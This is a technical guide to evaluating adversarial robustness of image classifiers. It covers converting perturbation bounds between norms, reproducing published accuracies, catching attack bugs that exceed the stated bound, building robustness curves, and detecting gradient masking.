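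Normalisation is harder to spot. Many networks subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the picture becomes a change of about 0.125 in the normalised input, and an attacker who applies an epsilon of 8/255 to the normalised input permits only 2/255 in the picture. Building the normalisation into the model is safest, because the attack then always works on pixels from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues pass 0 and 1 to the attack library as the pixel limits in their RobustBench tutorial, but a checkpoint from an author's own page may need different limits.

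Input size affects the L1 and L2 size of a perturbation. Suppose the code doubles the height and width of a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four. A perturbation added before the enlargement keeps its L-infinity size, but its L2 size doubles and its L1 size quadruples. Attacking before resizing is therefore a different experiment from attacking after it.

Resizing can change results even without an attacker. RobustBench used to resize its corrupted ImageNet images, which were already 224 by 224, to 256 by 256 and then crop them back to 224 by 224. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two models on that leaderboard swapped places.

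### Reproducing the published accuracy

Before changing anything, evaluators should run the checkpoint on clean test images, then under the published attack at the published bound. Measuring clean accuracy takes little time and reveals most loading errors, such as the wrong weights, a missing normalisation or colour channels in the wrong order. It would also distinguish the two CIFAR-10 checkpoints that share the name Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16.

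A wrong epsilon doesn't change clean accuracy, so the robust accuracy has to match the published figure too. If it is too high, the attack is probably too weak or its epsilon too small. If it is too low, the most likely cause is an epsilon on the wrong scale, though the new attack may also be better than the published one. RobustBench can run this check with one command, which takes the model name, dataset, number of images and epsilon. The documentation's ImageNet example uses 5,000 images and an epsilon of 0.0156862745 (4/255).

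The figures should agree more closely when more images are tested. For a model with a robust accuracy near 60%, random sampling of the images gives a standard deviation of about 7 points with 50 images and 1.5 points with 1,000. Using the full test set removes this source of error, and the remaining differences are small. For example, Addepalli and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 50.88% at 8/255 for their ResNet-18, and RobustBench lists 51.06%, with the same clean accuracy of 80.24%. A difference of two points on the full test set would need an explanation.

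### Which bounds contain which

Once the training bound is certain, the evaluator can compare it with the attack bound. Comparing the two epsilons is enough if both bounds use the same norm, but different norms require a short calculation.

Let $\delta$ be a perturbation of $d$ colour values, and let $m$ be the size of its largest single change. The sum of the squared changes is at least $m^2$, because it includes the largest change, and at most $d\,m^2$, because no other change is bigger. Taking square roots gives

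$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side when all values change by the same amount. L1 and L2 have a similar relation:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

A model that withstands every perturbation within its L-infinity training bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) also withstands every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 8/255, because a perturbation's L-infinity norm never exceeds its L2 norm. The guarantee doesn't extend to a larger L2 radius, because changing a single colour value by slightly more than 8 steps of 1/255 falls outside the training bound. Perturbations inside that bound can still have much larger L2 norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

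In the other direction, a model that withstands every change within L2 0.5 also withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.5 divided by 55.4, or 0.0090 (2.3/255). A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the divisor is the square root of that number, 388.

| Training bound | Other norm | Guaranteed size | Largest size inside the training bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | L2 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
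| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | L-infinity | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | L2 | 0.016 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | L-infinity | 2.0/255 | 255/255 |

(In the last row, the pixel range sets the maximum, since no value can change by more than the distance from black to white.)

An attack bound no larger than the guaranteed size lies inside the training bound, and one at least as large as the figure in the last column contains the whole training bound. Between these sizes, each bound includes some perturbations that the other excludes, so neither can meaningfully be called larger. The usual pairs all fall in this range, with L2 0.5 between 0.031 and 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and L2 3.0 between 0.016 and 6.09 for ImageNet.

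These conversions depend on the input size, so an L2 epsilon is incomplete without it. An L2 perturbation of 3.0, spread evenly, changes every value by 13.8 steps in a CIFAR-10 image, by 2.0 steps at 224 by 224, and by 1.5 steps at 299 by 299.

### Why the guarantees say little about measured robustness

The guarantees hold for each picture separately. If no perturbation within L-infinity 8/255 fools the model on a particular picture, then none within L2 0.031 does either. Over a whole test set, the true robust accuracy at L2 0.031 is therefore at least as high as at L-infinity 8/255. But a published robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, and the pictures where it missed them have no L-infinity guarantee to carry over to L2.

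The guaranteed L2 size of 0.031 is also a worst case over all possible models. It has to hold even for a model that fails as soon as one colour value changes by 9 steps, and a real network need not behave like that. In Croce and Hein's 2021 experiments, one L-infinity checkpoint kept 59.8% accuracy at L2 0.5, sixteen times the guaranteed size, so 0.031 would be a very poor estimate of where that model fails.

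The conversion is more useful as a check on an experiment. An L-infinity attack at 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of at most 0.435, so it stays within the training bound of an L2 0.5 checkpoint. If robust accuracy under this attack falls below the published value at L2 0.5, either the published value was too high or the evaluator used the wrong scale or weights. Once the evaluator has ruled out those errors, the result counts against the defence under the stated-bound rule.

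### What joint robustness in L1 and L-infinity guarantees

Robustness in two norms at once can guarantee more than robustness in either norm alone. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) works out what robustness in both L1 and L-infinity implies for the norms between them, including L2. The combination adds to the guarantee only when neither bound contains the other. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, this requires an L1 bound between 0.031 and 96.4, a range that includes the usual value of 12.

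Applied separately, the inequalities above give an L2 guarantee of 0.031 from L-infinity and 12 divided by 55.4, or 0.217, from L1. The larger of the two holds. A perturbation that escapes both bounds, however, has to be large in both norms. The smallest way to do this in L2 is to change one value by $\epsilon_\infty$ and spread the rest of the L1 size $\epsilon_1$ evenly over the other values, which gives

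$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

For CIFAR-10 this is 0.218, so combining the two bounds gains almost nothing.

Much more follows if the classifier is affine, which means that its decision boundaries are flat. If a flat boundary leaves both permitted sets on the same side, it also leaves every point on a straight line between them on that side. The classifier is then robust throughout the convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains both. Croce and Hein proved that the largest L2 ball inside the hull has radius

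$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ after the decimal point. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the radius is 0.614. (The 2021 paper prints 0.6178, a harmless discrepancy.) An affine classifier that is robust at the usual L1 and L-infinity sizes is therefore robust at the usual L2 size of 0.5 as well. For ImageNet, L1 255 and L-infinity 4/255 together give an L2 radius of 2.0, compared with 0.66 from the formula without the hull. The radius is close to the square root of $\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty$, and it does not shrink as pictures get larger.

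Networks with the common ReLU activation are affine only in pieces, so the larger guarantee applies only as far as the piece around a given picture extends. In 2019 Croce and Hein added a training term that pushes the edges of these pieces away from the training pictures, which gave provable guarantees for small networks.

For larger networks, their 2021 paper treats the hull radius as a rule of thumb. They fine-tuned one L-infinity ResNet-18 checkpoint with several pairs of L1 and L-infinity sizes. The hull formula predicted an L2 radius of about 0.62 for every pair, while the formula without the hull predicted radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The L2 robustness curves were similar for all pairs, which fits the hull formula much better. This result is encouraging but not a proof, because the curves are upper estimates from an attack on one small architecture.

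The L1 and L-infinity bounds overlap, but in the 2019 experiments on ordinarily trained models, none of the adversarial examples from either the L1 or the L-infinity attack lay inside the other attack's bound.

### Bounds at which every picture can look the same

Some attack bounds are too large for any model to withstand. On MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 is such a bound, because no pixel is further than 0.5 from middle grey and an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, which is correct only for the digits of one class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with a share of 11.35%, so the exact ceiling is slightly higher. (Sharma and Chen's retrained models, which got stuck at 11.35%, had presumably learned to output 1 for every picture.)

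The argument holds for any model, however it was trained. At L-infinity 0.5, the ceiling on robust accuracy is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. By the norm conversion, the same ceilings apply at L2 bounds of 14 for MNIST, 27.7 for CIFAR-10 and 194 for ImageNet at 224 by 224.

Peer reviewers have missed implausible robustness results. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described a paper accepted at a leading security conference that claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at L-infinity 0.5. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Its authors attributed this to the defence removing noise from the input, but Carlini pointed out that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than theirs. He found a bug in the evaluation code, and changing one line reduced accuracy to 0%. The authors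 revised the defence twice, and he broke each revision by changing a single line. A paper at the previous year's conference had plotted an attack success rate of about 30% at an L-infinity size of 2.5, although pixel values go no higher than 1.

Impossibly large bounds are still useful for testing the attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should eventually succeed on every picture, since it can replace the picture with one of another class. If it fails on any picture, the evaluator has applied it incorrectly.

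*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) evaluates a defence for image classifiers. On MNIST, a standard attack succeeded 20% of the time with a perturbation bound of 0.75, but less than 10% of the time with a bound of 1.0. The larger bound permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the drop must be a failure of the attack. An attack tailored to the defence later made the classifier output a chosen wrong class 92% of the time with a bound of only 0.25.

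*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on machine learning in voting, reports a similar symptom. A ResNet-20 kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a perturbation bound of 255/255, where accuracy should have been zero. The paper attributes this to gradient masking. Both faults could be seen in the numbers before anyone had designed a better attack.

### Perturbations that change the true label

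A perturbation can make a picture look like a different class at a size well below the one at which every picture can turn grey. A model that keeps its original answer on such a picture counts as robust, although a person would call that answer wrong. Addepalli and colleagues sort perturbations by whether a person would still give the original label. On CIFAR-10, they regard changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some pictures look partly changed and others look unchanged. At 32/255, many pictures have changed class, and Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that size irrelevant in practice.

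Contrast matters as well as size. In the printed examples, high-contrast pictures keep their class even at large bounds, while low-contrast ones lose it sooner. A single epsilon for a whole dataset is therefore stricter for some pictures than for others.

Whether the original class stays recognisable also depends on the model under attack. Gradient attacks on an adversarially trained model tend to add features of the wrong class, so that a frog begins to look like a deer. Attacks on an ordinary model, or attacks without gradients, tend to leave the class recognisable. This complicates experiments on released robust checkpoints, because a white-box attack at 16/255 is likely to produce images whose true label is in doubt.

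Addepalli and colleagues therefore based their main test at 16/255 on the gradient-free attacks Square Attack and RayS. Their WideResNet-34-10 scored 35.31% under those two and 26.57% under AutoAttack. The difference may come partly from altered images that no longer show the original class and partly from AutoAttack being stronger. Separating the two causes would require people to label the altered images.

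The same problem affects training, so it also affects the matched baselines that a comparison at 16/255 would need. Addepalli and colleagues used existing methods to train CIFAR-10 models at both 8/255 and 16/255. The results below come from AutoAttack at 8/255 and from GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, at 16/255.

| Method | Training bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
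|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the model trained for 16/255 gains 11 points of accuracy against perturbations of that size but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed pictures, did worse at 16/255 when trained for 16/255 than when trained for 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels, because the model is trained to answer "frog" for a picture that looks partly like a deer. A checkpoint with the right training bound can still be a poor baseline, so an author should compare it with a model trained for a smaller bound before relying on it.

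Even changes within 8/255 may sometimes alter what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture at EPFL in November 2024 where the audience saw two pictures altered within this bound. The changes had led a model to mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. When asked to choose from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. This is weak evidence, since it comes from two pictures and a restricted list of answers. But the experiment would be easy to repeat on a larger scale, and there is no good reason to assume that a larger test would find no effect.

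For perturbations without a customary epsilon, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) gives a rule for choosing the range of sizes to test. The maximum is the smallest size at which a model trained for that size falls below 25% accuracy, or at which the images confuse people. The minimum is the largest size at which such a model is still about as accurate as an ordinary model is on clean images. For Gabor noise, a textured pattern, this gave a range of 6.25 to 3,200, which experience with L-infinity would not have suggested.

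### An 8/255 attack that reached 83/255

Fort's note is mainly about an unintended mismatch between an attack's stated bound and the perturbations it produced. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an attack at L-infinity 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" to nearly zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had designed the defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network, computed on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, and his results did not match. He then found that the attackers' code let perturbations grow far beyond the stated bound. One altered image in his note differs from the original by 83/255.

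The error was that each round of the attack started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Each round ran PGD and correctly limited the change to 8/255 from its own starting picture, but the changes could add up across rounds. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the perturbation could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any picture grey. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and Fort published his note in January 2025.

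Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) published the corrected evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its official code and reproduced its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Attacks that respected the bound then reduced these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%, measured on 100 test images from each dataset. The defence was much weaker than its designers had claimed, but the near-zero result had depended on the bug. Fort reported a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, so the two CIFAR-100 results do not directly conflict.

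Reading the settings would not have exposed the error, because epsilon was 8/255 throughout. The way to catch it is to measure the finished pictures. AutoAttack does this automatically: in the RobustBench documentation, a run at 8/255 ends by printing a maximum L-infinity perturbation of 0.03137 and pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of 83/255 would have appeared as 0.325. For custom attacks, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final adversarial examples to disk and evaluating them with a separate script, against the original defence and data. The measurement itself takes a few lines:

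```python
# both sets of pictures use pixel values from 0 to 1
delta = (x_adv - x_original).flatten(1)
print(delta.abs().max().item() * 255)          # L-infinity, in steps
print(delta.norm(dim=1).max().item())          # L2
print(x_adv.min().item(), x_adv.max().item())  # pixel range
```

For an attack at 8/255, the first number should be at most 8, apart from a tiny rounding error. The original pictures have to come straight from the dataset, because the faulty code measured each round against the wrong starting point. The script takes the maximum over all pictures because an average could hide a few perturbations that are far too large. It should run only on the final pictures, because some attacks deliberately exceed the bound before they finish. One of the corrected attacks searches within 24/255 for the first 30% of its steps and within 16/255 for the next 30%, then returns to 8/255.

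## Running attacks away from the training bound

An attack that stays within its bound can still be too weak, and this is more likely at a bound for which nobody has tuned it. A single accuracy figure is little help in detecting the problem. Accuracies at many perturbation sizes are more useful, because certain patterns in them cannot occur if the attack is working. A plot of these accuracies against perturbation size for one norm is the model's robustness curve.

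### From distances to a curve

For each test image $i$, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest known perturbation that fools the model, with $d_i=0$ if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. On $n$ images, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if $d_i$ is larger than epsilon and 0 otherwise, so $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images that no known perturbation of size epsilon or less can break. Suppose an attack on two models trained for L-infinity 8/255 finds these distances on ten images, in steps of 1/255:

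- Model A: 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 17, 26
- Model B: 0, 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 18, 20, 22, 30

Five of model A's distances are larger than 8, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 50%. Repeating this count at other perturbation sizes gives both curves.

| Size | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 26/255 | 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

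Model A is ahead by 10 points at the training bound, and model B is ahead by 20 points at twice that size.

PGD works at one fixed size, so the simplest way to get a curve from it is to repeat the attack at every size on a grid. A binary search over epsilon for each image takes less compute. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* to draw curves for 16 defences. The search relies on the attack succeeding at every size above the smallest one that works. If PGD fails at 16/255 on an image that it could have broken at 9/255, the search continues above 16/255 and never finds the smaller perturbation.

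When evaluators test a grid of perturbation sizes, they should count an attack that succeeds at one size as a success at every larger size, since a perturbation of size 7/255 is also allowed at 8/255 and 16/255. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum-inspired attention models, carries the attack's loss over to larger sizes in the same way and also keeps the results of the separate runs. In 5 of 40 distinct cases, the loss from separate PGD runs fell at some larger size, which would be impossible if PGD always found the worst perturbation.

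A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation directly, so one run per image is enough for the whole curve. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB, now part of AutoAttack, for this purpose. At its current point, FAB replaces the network with a linear approximation, which makes the boundary between the true class $c$ and another class $l$ flat. If $f_c$ and $f_l$ are the two class scores, the distance to that boundary in the norm $p$ is

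$$\frac{|f_l-f_c|}{\|\nabla f_l-\nabla f_c\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

$q$ is 2 for L2 and 1 for L-infinity. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves to a point on or slightly beyond it, with a bias towards the original image. Whenever the network's prediction changes, FAB records the distance, moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues. It has no step size to tune and needs no epsilon.

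Whichever method produces the curve, it should include at least four perturbation sizes: zero, the training bound, the attack bound, and one large enough to bring accuracy to zero. The value at zero is the clean accuracy, and the value at the training bound can be compared with the published figure. The last size is used to check that the attack works. If the attack uses a different norm, the training bound can't be plotted on the same axis, so the evaluator needs a second curve in the training norm.

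In 2017, Mądry and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy against perturbation size in both L-infinity and L2. Their MNIST model was at least as accurate at smaller L-infinity sizes as at its training bound of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that bound. Testing only slightly below 0.3 would have given a very different impression of the model from testing only slightly above it.

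### Thirty defences under four norms

The largest recent study of this kind is *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026). It used seven minimum-norm attacks to measure curves in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

| Attack | Norms |
|---|---|
| PDPGD | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity |
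| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity |
| APGD-min | L1, L2, L-infinity |
| ALMA | L1, L2 |
| PDGD | L2 |
| DDN | L2 |
| σ-zero | L0 |

APGD-min is the paper's own adaptation of AutoAttack's PGD. It shrinks the permitted perturbation size after a success and expands it after a failure, whereas the original keeps it constant. Each attack could also run from five random starting points, if it supported them, and target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Any wrong answer counted as a success, even if it was not the targeted class.

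Scionis and colleagues count queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network, and allow each run at most 1,000. They take the smallest distance that any run finds for each image and call the resulting curve, the best the pool can give, the attack frontier. Running the whole pool would take tens of thousands of queries per image, so they looked for combinations that come close to the frontier with fewer queries.

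They score closeness by area. Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the frontier and $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the frontier reaches zero. The score is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

which is 100% when the attack matches the frontier everywhere. In the worked example, the area under model A's curve is its mean distance, 9.1 steps, and $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is 0.9 × 26, or 23.4. Another attack that needs 20 steps instead of 17 for one image has an area of 9.4 and scores 14.0/14.3, or 97.9%. At 18/255, however, that attack leaves 20% accuracy where the frontier leaves 10%. A score in the high nineties can therefore hide a sizeable error at a particular epsilon.

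A greedy procedure builds the ensembles, starting with no attacks. At each step, it considers every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100, and chooses the change that raises the average score most per added query. It stops when the budget runs out or no change raises the score. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 of the defences, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on the other 13. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points. However, nine of the 13 test models come from the same paper or model library as one of the 17, so the two groups were not fully independent.

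The best ensemble of attacks depends on the norm. With a budget of 4,000 queries, ALMA has the longest single run in the L2 ensemble, followed by PDGD and APGD-min. The L-infinity ensemble uses neither ALMA nor PDGD and spends 3,200 of its 4,000 queries on APGD-min. An evaluator who moves from L-infinity to L2 may therefore need different attacks as well as a different epsilon.

### Rankings that change with epsilon

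Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks over that range. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

C9 and C19, both CIFAR-10 models, are one pair whose curves cross under L2. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained C9 for L1, L2 and L-infinity together. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained C19 for L-infinity alone in 2023. At the usual L2 size of 0.5, the 12,000-query ensemble leaves C19 with 70.3% accuracy and C9 with 58.9%. The curves cross at a larger size, after which C9 has the higher accuracy, as model B does in the worked example. A paper that used L2 0.5 and a paper that used a much larger size would recommend different models, even if both ran their attacks correctly.

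The rank changes are a good reason to publish curves, but the counts somewhat overstate the problem. At perturbation sizes near zero, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. At very large sizes, every model's accuracy is close to zero, and a few images can change the order. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed solely beyond the reference size, which suggests that many of the L-infinity changes happen at smaller sizes. The accuracy gap at the attack bound, in percentage points, is more informative than the number of ranks a model has moved.

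Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that the ranking of defences can change with both the perturbation size and the number of attack iterations. A change with perturbation size can be a real property of the models. But if the ranking changes when the attack runs for longer, the shorter attack had not finished its search on at least one model, and only the longer run is worth using.

### AutoAttack away from the training norm

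Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained I3, one of the ImageNet models, for L-infinity. At L2 3.0, its accuracy is 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble of Scionis and colleagues. Of the 203 images in 1,000 that withstood AutoAttack, the ensemble therefore succeeded on at least 48. At L-infinity 4/255, where the attack norm matches the training norm, AutoAttack is slightly stronger, leaving 53.9% accuracy compared with 54.1% for the ensemble.

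I3 is the most extreme case, but other models show the same pattern. The gaps below are averaged over the models trained for each norm. A positive gap means that models kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than under the ensemble.

| Models | Trained for | Attacked at | AutoAttack minus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on CIFAR-10 | L2 | L2 0.5 | 0.0 points |
| 12 on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | L2 0.5 | 0.7 points |
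| 10 on ImageNet | L-infinity | L2 3.0 | 2.2 points |
| 12 on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | L-infinity 8/255 | −0.1 points |
| 10 on ImageNet | L-infinity | L-infinity 4/255 | −0.2 points |
| 4 on CIFAR-10 | L2 | L-infinity 8/255 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack misses L2 perturbations on models trained for L-infinity, but does fine on models trained for L2. The last row shows no such weakness for L-infinity attacks on L2-trained models, although four models are too few to settle that. Running AutoAttack alone is risky for an L2 experiment on an L-infinity checkpoint, which is a very common mismatch.

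Scionis and colleagues did not isolate the cause. More computation is one possible cause, since AutoAttack used an average of 2,204 queries per image on I3 under L2. But the 4,000-query ensemble already lowered accuracy to 16.8%, and under L-infinity the ensembles gained nothing from their larger budgets. The choice of attacks and their settings probably matters more. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) chose AutoAttack's losses and step-size rule after comparing them on models trained for L-infinity and L2, each under its own norm. They had no particular reason to check L-infinity models under L2.

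The third possibility is gradient masking that affects only some norms, as in a well-known MNIST case. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that their L-infinity model kept fairly good accuracy against L2 perturbations of size 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people on some images. Much of that robustness was illusory. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) recounts that decision-based attacks, which use only the class that the model returns, vastly outperformed gradient descent on this model under L1 and L2. In two examples printed in the paper, these attacks succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had explored.

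The same paper connects the effect to thresholding. Images of digits are almost black and white, so a network can withstand changes of up to 0.3 by learning filters that ignore small deviations from black. These filters also flatten the loss around the image. An L2 attack could succeed by changing a few pixels by a large amount, but the gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it doesn't help the attacker find the large ones. The L-infinity bound forbids those large changes, so missing them doesn't weaken an L-infinity attack.

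The results in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* are consistent with this account. Among the paper's models trained for a single norm, only the L-infinity model resisted gradient attacks well but did poorly against decision-based ones. Colour photographs have no such obvious threshold, so it is an open question whether a milder version of the effect explains the ImageNet gaps.

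### Retuning the attack

PGD settings that worked at the training bound may be too weak at another. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, which can move a colour value by 14/255 in total. With a bound of 8/255, that is enough to reach a given edge of the permitted range from 88% of starting values, but with a bound of 16/255 it is enough from only 44%. Raising epsilon alone therefore gives the attack a larger range than its steps can reliably cross.

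The usual remedy is to tie the step size to epsilon. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) lists two common recipes. One sets the step to a quarter of epsilon for L-infinity and a fifth for L2. The other sets it to twice epsilon divided by the number of steps, so the attack can cross the whole permitted range once. Steps can also be too large. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), which measures a change by how much pixel brightness moves and how far, found that a step chosen for a large bound only slowed the attack at a small one, so it limited the step to half the bound.

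Switching an attack to a different norm also requires changing how it takes steps. L-infinity attacks normally use only the sign of the gradient and move every colour value by the same amount. On a CIFAR-10 image, a sign step of 2/255 has an L2 length of 0.435, nearly the whole radius of an L2 bound of 0.5. L2 attacks instead follow the gradient itself, scaled to a chosen length.

AutoAttack's PGD starts with a step of twice epsilon and first checks its progress after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. Croce and Hein found that, with cross-entropy loss, this attack was stronger than the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 L-infinity models. The number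 of iterations stays at 100 whatever the bound.

Carlini and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an attack should use more iterations when the permitted perturbation is larger or the step size is smaller. They also give a more useful test, which is to double the iterations and see whether more attacks succeed. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, so 7 steps were not enough. An evaluator has to repeat the test at the attack bound, because passing it at 8/255 does not show that the attack has enough iterations at 16/255.

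Random restarts also matter more as the bound grows. *PDPGD* (2021) reports results for PGD on an adversarially trained MNIST model, given here as robust accuracy.

| L-infinity size | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.7% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.25 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 0.30 | 91.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |

Using 100 starts instead of one lowers accuracy by 1.0 point at a perturbation size of 0.20 and by 3.8 points at 0.30. On an ordinary model in the same paper, the benefit of extra starts also grew with perturbation size at first, then shrank once nearly every image had failed. An accuracy curve from single-start PGD can therefore be too high by a different amount at each size, which distorts its shape as well as its level. Carlini and colleagues say that ten starting points have worked in the past.

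### Telling robustness from a failed attack

Some results are warning signs whatever the defence.

| Result | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises as epsilon grows | The attack fails at the larger size | Carry over successes, then retune steps and restarts |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on size | Broken attack code or useless gradients | Fix this before reporting any figure |
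| Doubling the iterations lowers accuracy | The search has not finished | Keep doubling until accuracy settles |
| One-step FGSM beats PGD | Bad step size or loss | Plot the loss at each iteration |
| An attack without gradients breaks images that PGD missed | Gradient masking | Design an adaptive attack |
| Random noise breaks images that PGD missed | The attack ignores easy perturbations | Improve the attack, starting from those images |

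A minimum-norm attack can't fail the first check, because sorted distances always produce a falling curve. The same is true of any grid on which successes carry over to larger bounds. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* requires such a monotone curve before it accepts a claim of robustness. All 50 of its cases passed, but none could have failed, so the useful evidence came from the separate PGD runs. For a minimum-norm curve, the best substitute is to run a good fixed-size attack at the training and attack bounds and see whether it breaks any image whose reported distance is larger than the bound used.

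*Keep It Real* (2025) applied the high-epsilon check to defences that compress the image before classifying it, using 400 steps of PGD. The attack broke all of them except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to gradient masking. Passing this check, which means the attack succeeds, is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack allowed such large perturbations may succeed even with poor gradients and still miss most of the small perturbations that matter at the attack bound.

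*Busting the Paper Ballot* traces one form of gradient masking to rounding. Its two-class classifiers of ballot marks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and rounding then made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss avoids this, but its standard form needs the third-highest class score, so the paper uses a version modified for two-class models. On a CIFAR-10 defence with the same problem, Croce and Hein made PGD much more effective just by dividing the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

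Comparing PGD with an attack that uses no gradients tests for masking more directly, provided that the second attack is strong enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that only this type masks gradients. For most models, SPSA used only 16 random samples per estimate, on images with 784 pixels. It might have been weaker than PGD because its estimates were poor, so the finding that the Laplace RFC masks gradients is more convincing than the finding that the other types don't.

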